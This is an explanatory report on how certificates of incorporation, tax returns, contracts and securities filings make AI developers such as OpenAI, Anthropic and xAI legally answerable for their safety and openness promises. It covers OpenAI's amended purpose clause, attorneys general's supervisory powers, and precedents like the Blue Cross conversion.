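# How charters, tax returns and securities filings bind AI developers to their safety and openness promises

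## What these filings are and who can enforce them

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States have written promises about safety, openness and public benefit into documents they file with governments. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started as a charity, and a charity still controls it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is a for-profit company whose founding document names a public purpose as well as profit. State law officers, the tax authorities, securities regulators, courts and investors each have power over only some of these documents. The same sentence about benefiting humanity can therefore have real legal force in one document and almost none in another.

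OpenAI, for example, removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return, and no official had to approve the change. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the form that American charities send to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each year, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". In the 2024 return, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed in November 2025, the mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". (Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.)

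The mission of OpenAI's for-profit company is harder to change because it is written into the certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a corporation and states its purpose. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, and the nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting. OpenAI agreed to both terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), hereafter the California memorandum.

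Rewording the tax return did not amend the nonprofit's certificate. About three weeks before Altman signed the return, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) still used the phrase "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology" in describing the nonprofit's mission.

### Blog posts, contracts and filings

A company that publishes a promise on its own website can usually withdraw it the same way. Readers have no general right to enforce the promise, although a regulator may act if it misled customers, and investors may sue if it misled them. The "OpenAI Charter", a statement of principles from 2018, began as a promise of this kind. It is not a charter in the legal sense, which means a certificate of incorporation.

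A contract binds the parties that sign it, and in most cases only they can sue to enforce it or release each other from it. The California memorandum is a contract between the OpenAI nonprofit and the attorney general. They agreed to take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. OpenAI also promised in the memorandum that its company would publish the OpenAI Charter, which it described as the principles by which the company would carry out its mission. How far that obliges the company to follow the Charter is open to argument.

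A statute requires an organisation to submit a filing to a public authority, and that statute determines the filing's legal effect. A certificate of incorporation legally establishes the organisation, and directors have to act within its stated purpose until someone amends it by the procedure the law lays down. A tax return or share prospectus only describes the organisation. The filer may face penalties for a false description, but accurately describing this year's mission does not oblige anyone to keep it next year. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but the words were not legally binding (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

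### The documents and who receives them

Charities and companies file different documents. OpenAI has a nonprofit at the top and a company below it, so it has to file several kinds.

| Filing | Who receives it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | The state where the organisation incorporates | At founding and at each amendment | Anyone who orders a copy |
| Charity registration | State attorney general (in California) | After first receiving assets, then yearly | Anyone, online |
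| Form 1023 | IRS | Once, to gain tax exemption | Anyone, from the charity or the IRS |
| Form 990 | IRS, with a copy to California | Every year | Anyone, from the charity, the IRS or California |
| S-1 | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Before the first public sale of shares | Anyone, once the company files it publicly |
| Annual and quarterly reports | SEC | After that sale | Anyone, online |

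The certificate that created OpenAI in December 2015 is very short, with only eight articles. The certificate of its for-profit company runs to 30 pages, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, an article from a firm that sells incorporation services. That certificate has to set out the rights of several kinds of stock as well as a mission.

With a few exceptions, a charity must register with the California attorney general if it does business in the state or holds charitable assets there (money and property that it may use only for its charitable purpose). OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) came with copies of the 2015 certificate and of the bylaws, the corporation's internal rules. In the form, which its president signed under penalty of perjury, OpenAI wrote that it "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". Charities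 must register within thirty days of first receiving assets. OpenAI reported first receiving assets on 7 January 2016, and the attorney general's office stamped the form on 28 August 2017, more than eighteen months past the deadline. Anyone can download such registrations and copies of federal returns through the search tool described on the California Attorney General's *Charities* page.

An organisation applies for 501(c)(3) status, the federal tax exemption for charities, by describing its purpose and plans to the IRS on Form 1023. OpenAI applied on 1 September 2016, and the IRS granted the exemption in a letter dated 3 November. Form 990 is the annual return, which includes a short mission statement. Under the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, a charity must let the public inspect both forms, including the application's supporting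 papers and any letters from the IRS about it. The charity has to keep each annual return available for only three years.

A company files an S-1 with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. The main part of the S-1 is the prospectus, which investors read before they buy. A company can first submit a draft confidentially. Anthropic (2026) did so on 1 June 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. The SEC reviews these documents but does not vouch for them. Anthropic's S-1 carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the prospectus accurate or adequate, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

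### Nonprofits, public benefit corporations and the right to sue

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It can earn money and control a business, but it may not hand out its profits to the people who run it. OpenAI's 2015 certificate ruled out stock. The bylaws it filed in 2017 made the serving directors the corporation's only members and gave members the exclusive right to elect and remove directors, so the directors chose their own successors and no outside voters could replace them.

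Directors of any corporation owe fiduciary duties, meaning they must by law act with care and put the organisation's interests before their own. In an ordinary company, those duties favour the stockholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties. A charity's directors must instead serve its purpose. Under the California memorandum, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it exists to benefit.

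A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate. The benefit named in Anthropic's certificate is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. This duty to balance is looser than a charity's duty to its mission. When OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a PBC, Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, objected that the new company's directors would not have to put the mission above all else unless the certificate required it. The final terms partly met this objection. Directors may consider only the mission on safety and security matters, but the ordinary balance applies to everything else.

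These duties have little effect unless someone can take a breach to court. Courts hear a claim only from someone with standing, the legal right to bring it, and members of the public usually lack standing to enforce a charity's duties. A charity's beneficiaries are too numerous and too hard to identify for each to sue, so the law lets the attorney general sue on their behalf. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

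Donors usually have no standing either. CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, a chapter of a law textbook, illustrates the rule with a case in which a Connecticut court dismissed a suit against Yale University by a donor's heir, alumni donors and current students. Insiders have a better chance. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, a minority of a California college's trustees sued the majority for diverting its assets from their charitable purpose. The majority argued that only the attorney general could bring such a case, but the state's supreme court let the minority sue.

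This arrangement leaves much of the enforcement to a few public offices. Goodwin, in *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts*, considers it virtually impossible for attorneys general to monitor how every charity uses gifts made for a specific purpose. Brody writes in the *Indiana Law Journal* that few attorneys general have the money or inclination to enforce the law aggressively.

Delaware law lets stockholders who own enough of a public benefit corporation (PBC) sue over how its directors balance stockholders' financial interests with the public benefit, but it gives no such right to the people the benefit is meant to serve.

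### How OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI took their present form

OpenAI's founders set it up as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, with a cap on what investors could earn. By late 2024 investors wanted the cap removed, and OpenAI took in $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it restructured (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for a different plan, and in 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. On 28 October 2025 it announced the new structure, in which the for-profit business is OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit is the OpenAI Foundation.

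The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the shares at the time of the restructuring. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Gioino wrongly described the other owners' 74% of the equity as the share of control the nonprofit had ceded. The overlap between the two boards is a better reason to doubt the foundation's independence. Every foundation director at the time also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release.

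Anthropic has been a PBC since 2021 and was never a charity. It holds no charitable assets, and no attorney general represents its beneficiaries. It designed its own check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors, although the founders are likely to have a say over one of those seats. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Two days later, McQue (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that critics expect the listing to test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. There is little precedent because the other listed PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller.

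Musk's AI company, xAI, incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a PBC. Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its public impact every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. In May 2024 xAI gave up the status and the obligations that came with it. State records showed the change, but it drew press attention only the following year, in reports such as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

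### Five questions about a filed promise

How much a promise in a filing is worth depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Which text binds? An organisation may state its mission in several documents at once, in different words. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the missing "safely", told readers that OpenAI's boards would be hard to hold accountable for safety if the mission did not mention it. The worry is much more serious if the certificate lacks the word than if only the tax return does.
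2. Who can enforce it? An attorney general, the IRS, the SEC, a stockholder and the other party to a contract may each have a claim, and seldom the same one.
3. What can a court order? Blocking a sale or returning assets to charitable use protects a mission directly. Damages for investors who relied on a false statement do not.
4. How long does the right last? Time limits bar old claims, and some rights depend on other facts. The nonprofit's veto over changes to the OpenAI company's mission lasts only while it holds a special class of stock.
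5. Who can change the text? Anthropic's 2021 certificate committed it to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions have "the long term benefit of humanity" instead, as the software developer Willison (2026) found on comparing them. In Delaware an amendment of this kind ordinarily takes a vote of the directors and the stockholders, and no regulator has to agree to it.

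## The purpose clause in a nonprofit's certificate of incorporation

OpenAI's nonprofit once promised openness in its purpose clause. Its December 2015 certificate committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open-sourcing software means publishing its code under a licence that lets anyone use, study and change it. Not for Private Gain (2025), the coalition of critics, dates the amended certificate that replaced the purpose clause to 23 April 2020.

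Delaware's attorney general quoted the replacement in a December 2024 brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) repeated the quotation. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent this petition to California's attorney general on 9 April 2025, asking for a lawsuit to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

### What OpenAI changed in 2020

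| Subject | 2015 certificate | 2020 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of purpose | "charitable and/or educational" | "charitable" |
| Specific purpose | To fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence" | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
| Research | Funding it | "conducting and/or funding" it |
| Safety | No mention | The corporation "may also" support efforts "to safely develop and distribute such technology" |
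| Public benefit | The technology "will benefit the public" | Same words |
| Release | To "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" | To "seek to distribute it for the public benefit when applicable" |

OpenAI kept the qualifiers in the sentence about release but replaced "open source technology" with "distribute it". This made the commitment much easier to meet, because a company can distribute a product without showing anyone how it works. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers dated 15 May, cited free access to ChatGPT as evidence that OpenAI was delivering on its mission. More than 500 million people were using ChatGPT by then, but they could not inspect or copy the model behind it.

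The petitioners wrote that safe AI was core to the charity's purpose under both the 2015 and 2020 versions of the purpose clause. The 2015 clause does not support this claim, although OpenAI did write in its 2017 registration form that it wanted to help the world build safe AI. The 2020 clause mentions safety only among the things the corporation may do, so it imposes no duty. Delaware's Department of Justice, however, included safe development when it described the mission in October 2025.

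The directors could make these changes on their own. OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016 gave the members, who were the directors, a vote on any amendment to the certificate. The certificate ruled out members, which would also leave the decision with the directors. Neither document required a donor, a court or a regulator to agree. In August 2017 the nonprofit had three directors, Christopher Clark, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, so any two of them could have rewritten its purpose.

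### How a purpose clause binds directors and property

A purpose clause limits what directors may do, and it also attaches to the property the charity receives.

The limit on directors comes from corporate law. An act outside a corporation's stated purpose is *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers"), and a court can stop it. Delaware's leading case on charities is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over how members of the Kirby family ran their charitable foundation. The state's supreme court judged the foundation's directors by the rules for company directors, which allow a deal with an insider if the deal is fair or if disinterested directors approve it. OpenAI's bylaws follow this approach rather than the stricter rules on self-dealing that apply to trustees.

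Under *Oberly*, a charity's directors also have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets, and any action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is ultra vires. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) relied on this rule in opposing OpenAI's restructuring. It added that a transaction that clearly threatens the charitable purpose does not bind the charity, even if disinterested directors approved it.

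The rule about property comes from trust law. California courts treat a charity as holding the property it accepts in trust for its declared purposes, as though the donor had attached that condition. They can take the property away from a charity that abandons the trust. In 1953 California's supreme court, in an opinion by Justice Traynor, upheld a trial court's order against the Los Angeles County Pioneer Society, which had repudiated its charitable trust. The order made another charity, the Historical Society of Southern California, trustee of everything the Pioneer Society held.

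OpenAI's founders put similar language in the 2015 certificate. It declared the corporation's property "irrevocably dedicated" to the purposes in the purpose clause.

### Whether an amendment frees property the charity already holds

If a charity collects money under one purpose and then lawfully amends its certificate, California trust law suggests that the old purpose still binds that money. Delaware corporate law gives the directors more freedom.

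The main California authority is *Holt*, the case in which minority trustees won the right to sue. Their college had trained osteopaths, physicians who emphasize the muscles and skeleton and treatment by manipulation, since 1914. In 1961 the majority of the trustees began turning it into a conventional medical school. They applied for accreditation and amended the articles of incorporation to rename it the California College of Medicine. Three of the 26 trustees sued the other 23.

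The attorney general had reviewed the plan and declined to act, concluding that it would not harm the public interest. Traynor (1964), in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, called this test "clearly incorrect" because a charity may use its assets only for the purposes for which it received them, even if another use would also benefit the public. The majority also pointed out that the articles covered every branch of learning related to health. Traynor replied that the articles still described an osteopathic college, so if the complaint was accurate, the college could teach conventional medicine only to the extent that it helped train osteopaths.

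A California appeals court ruled similarly in 1977. Queen of Angels Hospital was a charity formed in 1927 mainly to run a hospital, though its articles also allowed other medical charity, according to Quimbee's *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*. After the hospital ran into financial trouble, the charity leased it to an outside operator and planned to spend the proceeds on medical clinics. The court ruled that it could not use the hospital's assets this way. In a passage that the petitioners quote, the judges asked whether the new use fitted the charity's own purposes and charter, and wrote that "the issue is not the desirability of the new use".

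These cases help the petitioners, but neither charity had amended its purpose clause. The trustees in *Holt* had changed only the college's name. The court decided only that the suit could proceed, so Traynor assumed the minority's allegations were true. He left open whether *cy pres*, a doctrine that lets courts approve a new charitable purpose in some circumstances, might apply.

The petitioners cite *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (1953) to argue that OpenAI could not use money given before the amendment, or products developed with that money, for the new mission. In that tax case, the Supreme Court of California decided that a Methodist charity running homes for the elderly had wrongly been refused tax relief. In the passage the petitioners quote, the court ruled out using the charity's assets for anything other than charitable purposes. That does not settle their point, because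 OpenAI's 2020 purpose is also charitable.

The reasoning in *Holt* supports them better. If trustees cannot redirect a charity's assets by changing what it does, it would be strange if they could do so by amending a document first.

*Oberly* is less favourable to donors. The ultra vires test compares the directors' conduct with the certificate, which Delaware law lets them amend. After a valid amendment, keeping code secret no longer conflicts with the certificate. On this view, donors who attach no conditions to a gift accept that the corporation's purposes may change. But the directors still owe their special duty when they vote on the amendment, so an attorney general could challenge the vote itself as a threat to the charity's goals.

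The choice between Delaware and California law could therefore decide a case. Courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs, such as its bylaws and board meetings. The petitioners accept that Delaware law governs those matters at OpenAI, but argue that California law governs the charitable assets because OpenAI built them up in California and has always had its headquarters there. They cite *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), a California decision that recognised an exception where another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. OpenAI declined to argue the point while it was cooperating with both attorneys general.

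The words "irrevocably dedicated" do not clearly favour either side, because they could tie property to the purposes in force when OpenAI received it or to the purposes as later amended. Under the same article, if OpenAI dissolved, its remaining assets could go to any tax-exempt charitable, educational or religious organisation, or to a government for a public purpose. Since this allowed the money to leave AI entirely, the drafters probably did not mean to commit it to open-source software for ever.

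Even if the petitioners had won completely on this point, the win might have covered fairly little money. The nonprofit raised $130.5 million from donors, according to Not for Private Gain, but had spent much of it before the amendment. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2020 listed total assets of $31.0 million at the start of the year and $21.4 million at the end. Those figures may understate the value of the nonprofit's stake in its for-profit business. The technology that donations had paid for was potentially far more valuable, but it had left the nonprofit the year before.

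### How the 2019 subsidiary took work outside the clause

A purpose clause binds the corporation that adopts it but does not automatically bind companies it controls. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, and moved its existing work, its computing resources and most of its staff there. The nonprofit kept control of the partnership and a right to some of its future profits.

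OpenAI's stated reason was the cost of computing. It told the attorney general that GPT-3, its 2020 language model, needed over 17,000 times as much computing power as the first GPT model from two years earlier. It did not believe donations could pay for such growth. Investors in the partnership's first funding round could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any profit above that cap would go to the nonprofit.

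According to OpenAI, the nonprofit received fair value for what it gave up. In return for "certain assets" it got a capped stake in the partnership, at a price based on an independent valuation its board had requested. It also kept a right to the profits above investors' caps.

If the valuation was sound, the charity did not lose money on the exchange, but a fair price does not bind the new owner to a promise about how the asset will be used. When a charity sells a building at market value, it must spend the proceeds on its purposes, but the buyer can generally use the building for anything. After the exchange, the clause applied to the stake the nonprofit received, which could not be open-sourced. It never applied directly to later models, which the for-profit business developed with investors' money.

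The nonprofit could still influence those models through its control of the business. Its directors had to exercise that control in line with the charity's purpose, and OpenAI adopted safeguards to help them do so. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and only directors without a stake could vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

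The for-profit entities also had commitments in their own operating agreements, the contracts that set out how a company runs and what its owners may expect. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed one affiliate, opens with a warning to investors that the company's duty to OpenAI's mission and the principles of the OpenAI Charter takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The company may never make a profit, and it may reinvest its cash in research without owing its owners anything.

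This was a strong commitment compared with what many companies offer, and Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the move to a PBC would weaken it. But members of the public ordinarily cannot enforce an operating agreement, because they are not parties to it. The warning in the Aestas agreement also describes the mission as ensuring that safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits everyone, and does not mention open source.

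### The petition and OpenAI's reply

The petitioners and OpenAI's lawyers disagree about what the nonprofit had to preserve. The petitioners say it had to keep its assets devoted to the particular purposes it received them for, under a board with real control. OpenAI's lawyers focus on whether the nonprofit received fair value, kept legal control and continued to pursue its mission.

The petitioners concede that the 2019 structure was "technically acceptable" because the nonprofit's board controlled the new business. They argue that this control failed in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and then had to reinstate him after threats from staff and from Microsoft, the largest investor. They say the 2020 amendment illegally diverted charitable assets for private benefit. They propose valuing the assets properly and transferring them to one or more independent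 nonprofits.

OpenAI answered that its charitable assets now consist mainly of its stakes in the for-profit business, and that nobody had diverted those stakes. It said that the nonprofit had exchanged its earlier assets for fair value, and that employees' shares served the mission by helping OpenAI recruit. It attributed Altman's return in 2023 to support from virtually all employees and noted that it had since added five independent directors. It compared itself to Mozilla, a nonprofit whose for-profit subsidiary makes the Firefox browser.

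In the letter, OpenAI's lawyers do not respond to the argument about the open-source amendment. They distinguish three of the petition's cases, which concerned fraudulent telephone fundraising and the transfer of charitable property to a charity's own members, but do not discuss *Holt* or *Queen of Angels*, which are much closer to the dispute over openness. They write that the nonprofit has "always" existed to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. They cite the OpenAI Charter of 2018 for this mission, but the 2015 certificate mentions neither artificial general intelligence nor humanity.

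The petitioners' evidence of a profit motive is also weak. They rely mainly on timing, since Microsoft first invested in 2019 and OpenAI dropped the clause the following April. But OpenAI had held back the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, months before Microsoft's investment, because it feared misuse. The petitioners also accept that there are meaningful arguments against open-sourcing AI.

They also claimed that OpenAI should have reported the 2019 transfer to California's attorney general. OpenAI replied that it had, citing an annual report dated 30 November 2020, about twenty months after it announced the new structure.

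### Could anyone have forced OpenAI to release GPT-4?

OpenAI released GPT-4 as a product in March 2023 but kept its weights secret. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run or modify the model. Even if the 2015 clause had still been in force, it is very unlikely that anyone could have used it to make OpenAI publish them. The wording gave the directors several defences:

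- "The corporation" meant the nonprofit. The for-profit business developed GPT-4, so a claimant would have had to show that the nonprofit's directors had a duty to make that business publish the weights.
- "Will seek to" calls for an effort and does not guarantee a result. Directors who seriously considered publication and rejected it could argue that they had complied.
- "Open source" had no definition in the certificate. Weights are not source code, and lawyers could argue over whether the term covers them. In 2016 OpenAI told the IRS that it would share "software" under open-source licences but keep ownership of its intellectual property, according to *The Ultimate Objective Is to Make AI Self-Aware & Autonomous* (2024), a repost of an Associated Press story. Owning something is compatible with licensing it openly, so the statement about ownership would not have helped OpenAI much.
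- "Technology" appears without "all" or "any". OpenAI could have pointed to what it had already released, such as OpenAI Gym, a 2016 toolkit for testing learning algorithms.
- "For the public benefit" would have let directors weigh the risks. They could have refused if they believed that criminals would misuse the weights, or that competitors would copy the model without adequate safety precautions.
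- "When applicable" is the vaguest phrase. It might cover every case in which OpenAI had something it could open-source, or only the cases in which the board thought open-sourcing appropriate. A court would probably have deferred to a decision the directors made in good faith.

An attorney general could have brought the case, and under *Holt* a dissenting director might have, but ChatGPT's users and outside researchers could not have.

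Microsoft could probably have joined the case too, to defend its contract. In *Holt*, the trustees wanted to block an agreement between the college and the California Osteopathic Association, and Traynor held that the association had to be a party to the suit. Microsoft had exclusive rights to sell access to OpenAI's technology, according to the *Petition for Attorney General Action*, and publishing the weights would have made those rights much less valuable.

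A challenge to OpenAI's general policy of secrecy would have been more likely to succeed than a demand that it open-source one model. The claimant would have needed evidence that the directors had stopped considering openness at all, or had given it up to please investors. *Holt* allowed trustees to ask a court to declare what their charity's purposes were and whether planned conduct would breach them. Such a declaration might have required OpenAI's directors to consider open-sourcing each new model, while leaving them free to decide against it for GPT-4.

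## How state attorneys general supervise charities, and what they have done with the power

OpenAI's nonprofit answers to two attorneys general: Delaware's, because OpenAI incorporated there, and California's, because OpenAI has its headquarters and charitable assets there. Both have wide powers, but state officials have used such powers mostly when a charity was selling something valuable or its insiders were taking its money, and less often when its mission changed.

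### California's powers, step by step

California's main charity law is the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which starts at section 12580 of the state's Government Code. Under section 12598, as printed in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), the attorney general is primarily responsible for protecting charitable assets and making sure charities comply with their articles of incorporation (California's term for a certificate of incorporation). The office therefore supervises whether a charity follows its stated purpose, as well as how it handles its money.

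The Act also covers charities from other states if they do business or hold property in California for charitable purposes. Having an office or employees in the state counts as doing business, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* (2017). Under section 12592, as printed in Justia's *2009 California Government Code*, the Act applies whatever a charity's founding documents say.

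After registering, a charity files a renewal form every year with a copy of its Form 990. If it takes in $2 million or more, not counting some government money, it must also have an independent accountant audit its finances and make the results public. Staff at the attorney general's registry review the filings and refer some to the office's lawyers and auditors.

Section 12588 lets the attorney general investigate whether a charity is carrying out the purposes stated in its articles. The office does not need a complaint or evidence of theft to begin. With at least 14 days' notice, it can order anyone to testify under oath and hand over records, and a court can enforce the order like a subpoena. An investigation usually takes six months to a few years. The findings stay confidential unless the office brings a formal case, so outsiders cannot tell whether it examined OpenAI's 2020 amendment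 and decided not to act.

The office generally stays out of disputes between directors unless a complaint suggests a significant loss of charitable assets. Under that policy, the OpenAI board's decision to fire and then reinstate Sam Altman in 2023 would not normally have led to a case by itself.

If the attorney general does sue, the office can ask a court to:

- recover charitable money, with lost income and interest;
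- remove directors or officers;
- forbid particular acts;
- appoint a receiver to take charge of the assets;
- dissolve the charity.

When the state wins, the defendants pay its reasonable legal and investigation costs. The attorney general has ten years to bring most such suits, longer than many private claimants get. No court can modify or end a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party to the case.

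### Which transactions need notice or consent

A California charity must give the attorney general 20 days' notice before disposing of all or substantially all of its assets. To become a business, it needs the attorney general's written consent, which will be given only if all its charitable assets go to another charity.

Hospitals face a stricter review. A nonprofit that runs one needs the attorney general's consent to sell it or transfer control, and the office must hold at least one public meeting. If the hospital has 50 or more beds, the office also hires an expert to study how the deal would affect local health care.

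The California Department of Justice describes these as rules for corporations formed in California. OpenAI's nonprofit was formed in Delaware, so the 20-day rule probably did not apply when the nonprofit moved its staff and technology into a for-profit partnership in 2019. But the department argues that California corporate law may govern an out-of-state charity, particularly if the charity has little contact with its home state and important California interests are at stake. It cites *Lidow*, as OpenAI's critics did.

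The handbook does not list rewriting a purpose clause among the transactions that require notice or consent, although the attorney general's office can investigate such amendments. An AI charity could therefore delete a promise of openness from its purpose clause and tell the state afterwards, even though a California hospital charity needs permission to sell its building.

### What a late, lapsed or false registration costs

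The penalties for bad paperwork are small for a charity of OpenAI's size. The table draws on *Delinquency*, the California Department of Justice's help page for charities that have missed a filing, and on the current text of section 12591.1 published by Counsel Stack.

| Failure | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| Filing late | $25 for each month or part of a month |
| Letting registration lapse | No operating or soliciting donations in California; possible loss of state tax exemption |
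| Any violation of the Act | Up to $1,000 for each act, plus $100 a day if the charity does not correct it after notice |
| A material false statement in a filing | An order to stop, as well as the penalties above |
| A violation meant to deceive a charity or individual | Up to $10,000 |

OpenAI registered more than eighteen months late. The late fee, at $25 a month, would have come to $475. A charity may not pay late fees out of charitable assets, and directors who let avoidable penalties build up may have to cover the loss themselves.

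Losing the right to operate in California would be far more serious for OpenAI, but a charity can normally prevent that by submitting the missing forms and fees. The sanction therefore helps get paperwork filed but does little to make a charity keep the promises in it.

The rules on false statements have a similar gap. To prove that OpenAI's 2017 registration falsely claimed it wanted to share its plans openly, the attorney general would need evidence that OpenAI did not want to do so when its president signed the form. Evidence that it later changed its mind would not be enough. A perjury charge would also depend on what the signer believed at the time.

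### Delaware's power to act for beneficiaries

Delaware does not require charities to register before they ask the public for money. Its attorney general relies more on the office's traditional role of representing a charity's beneficiaries.

The attorney general's role in supervising charities comes from English common law, the rules that judges built up case by case. From the fifteenth century, English courts enforced trusts that benefited the community, and the attorney general brought the cases for the Crown. The US Supreme Court confirmed in 1844 that American courts could enforce charitable trusts even without a statute authorizing it, according to *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016).

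Delaware's attorney general can sue a charity's directors for breach of duty in the Court of Chancery, the state's specialist court for corporate disputes, as Attorney General Oberly did in *Oberly v. Kirby*. The attorney general can also ask the court to revoke a corporation's charter for abusing its powers, though that would be an extreme response to a broken promise about openness.

Because charities don't file yearly reports with the Delaware attorney general's office, it relies heavily on other people to report problems. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened the OpenAI review in October 2024 in response to news that the nonprofit planned to become a for-profit company, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. OpenAI had dropped its open-source commitment four years earlier, and neither Delaware's nor California's attorney general publicly challenged that change at the time.

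### Blue Cross of California and the price of a conversion

The best-known California precedent for OpenAI's restructuring is the conversion of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer. State officials first approved a deal that set nothing aside for charity, but later recovered about $3.2 billion for it. The state's health plan regulator, the Commissioner of Corporations, led the negotiations rather than the attorney general.

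In 1993 Blue Cross sold shares in WellPoint Health Networks, a new for-profit subsidiary, to the public for $517 million, according to *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*, a company history. California expected a nonprofit that became a business to compensate the public for its years of tax exemption, normally by giving the full value of its assets to a charitable foundation. But Blue Cross itself remained a nonprofit and the parent of its subsidiary, as OpenAI did when it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019.

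The Department of Corporations decided in 1994 that the deal had failed to protect the charity's assets. Blue Cross offered $100 million. The commissioner, Gary Mendoza, refused because the offer was far below the value the company had built up as a charity, according to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*. The department hired independent consultants to value the business. It also required Blue Cross to dedicate its 80% stake in WellPoint to charity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996).

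Blue Cross eventually agreed to give up all its assets, worth over $3.2 billion, about 32 times its first offer. The assets went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation (Consumer Reports, 2013). The foundations received a mix of cash and shares in the new company, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004). The California Endowment still has more than $3 billion.

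WellPoint's shares traded on the stock market, so Mendoza, like anyone else, could see that $100 million was far too little. An official investigating a change of mission would lack that advantage, because a promise to publish research has no market price.

The settlement also did not make the insurer keep its old mission. Blue Cross became a business, and the foundations took over the charitable work. Critics of OpenAI wanted a similar remedy when they asked California to move OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits. Such a transfer could have paid for a great deal of safety research, but it would not have required OpenAI's company to publish anything or make its models safer.

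Officials secured less for charity in some earlier conversions. The conversion of the insurer Health Net created the California Wellness Foundation in 1992, according to USC's *Health Philanthropy*. Consumer advocates criticised this and other early health-plan conversions for undervaluing what the charities gave up. When a charity sells its assets for less than they are worth, the buyers keep the difference unless a regulator reopens the deal, as California did with Blue Cross.

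Regulators elsewhere later became more willing to reject conversions. By late 2003, Maryland and Kansas had turned down their Blue Cross plans' proposals to convert, and North Carolina's plan had withdrawn its own (Gray 2003, *In This Issue*).

### The Hershey sale and the politics of a local employer

In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general blocked the sale of the Hershey chocolate company, although the sale would probably have made the charity that controlled it richer. Milton Hershey had left control of the company to a trust that supports a boarding school for needy children. The trust held most of its wealth in Hershey shares, which is risky for any investor, and in July the trustees announced that they wanted to sell. Wrigley, the chewing-gum company, offered about $12.5 billion for the whole of Hershey.

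Residents and workers in the town of Hershey protested the sale. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop it because of the harm it could do to the community. In September a judge issued a preliminary injunction, and the trustees then gave up the sale.

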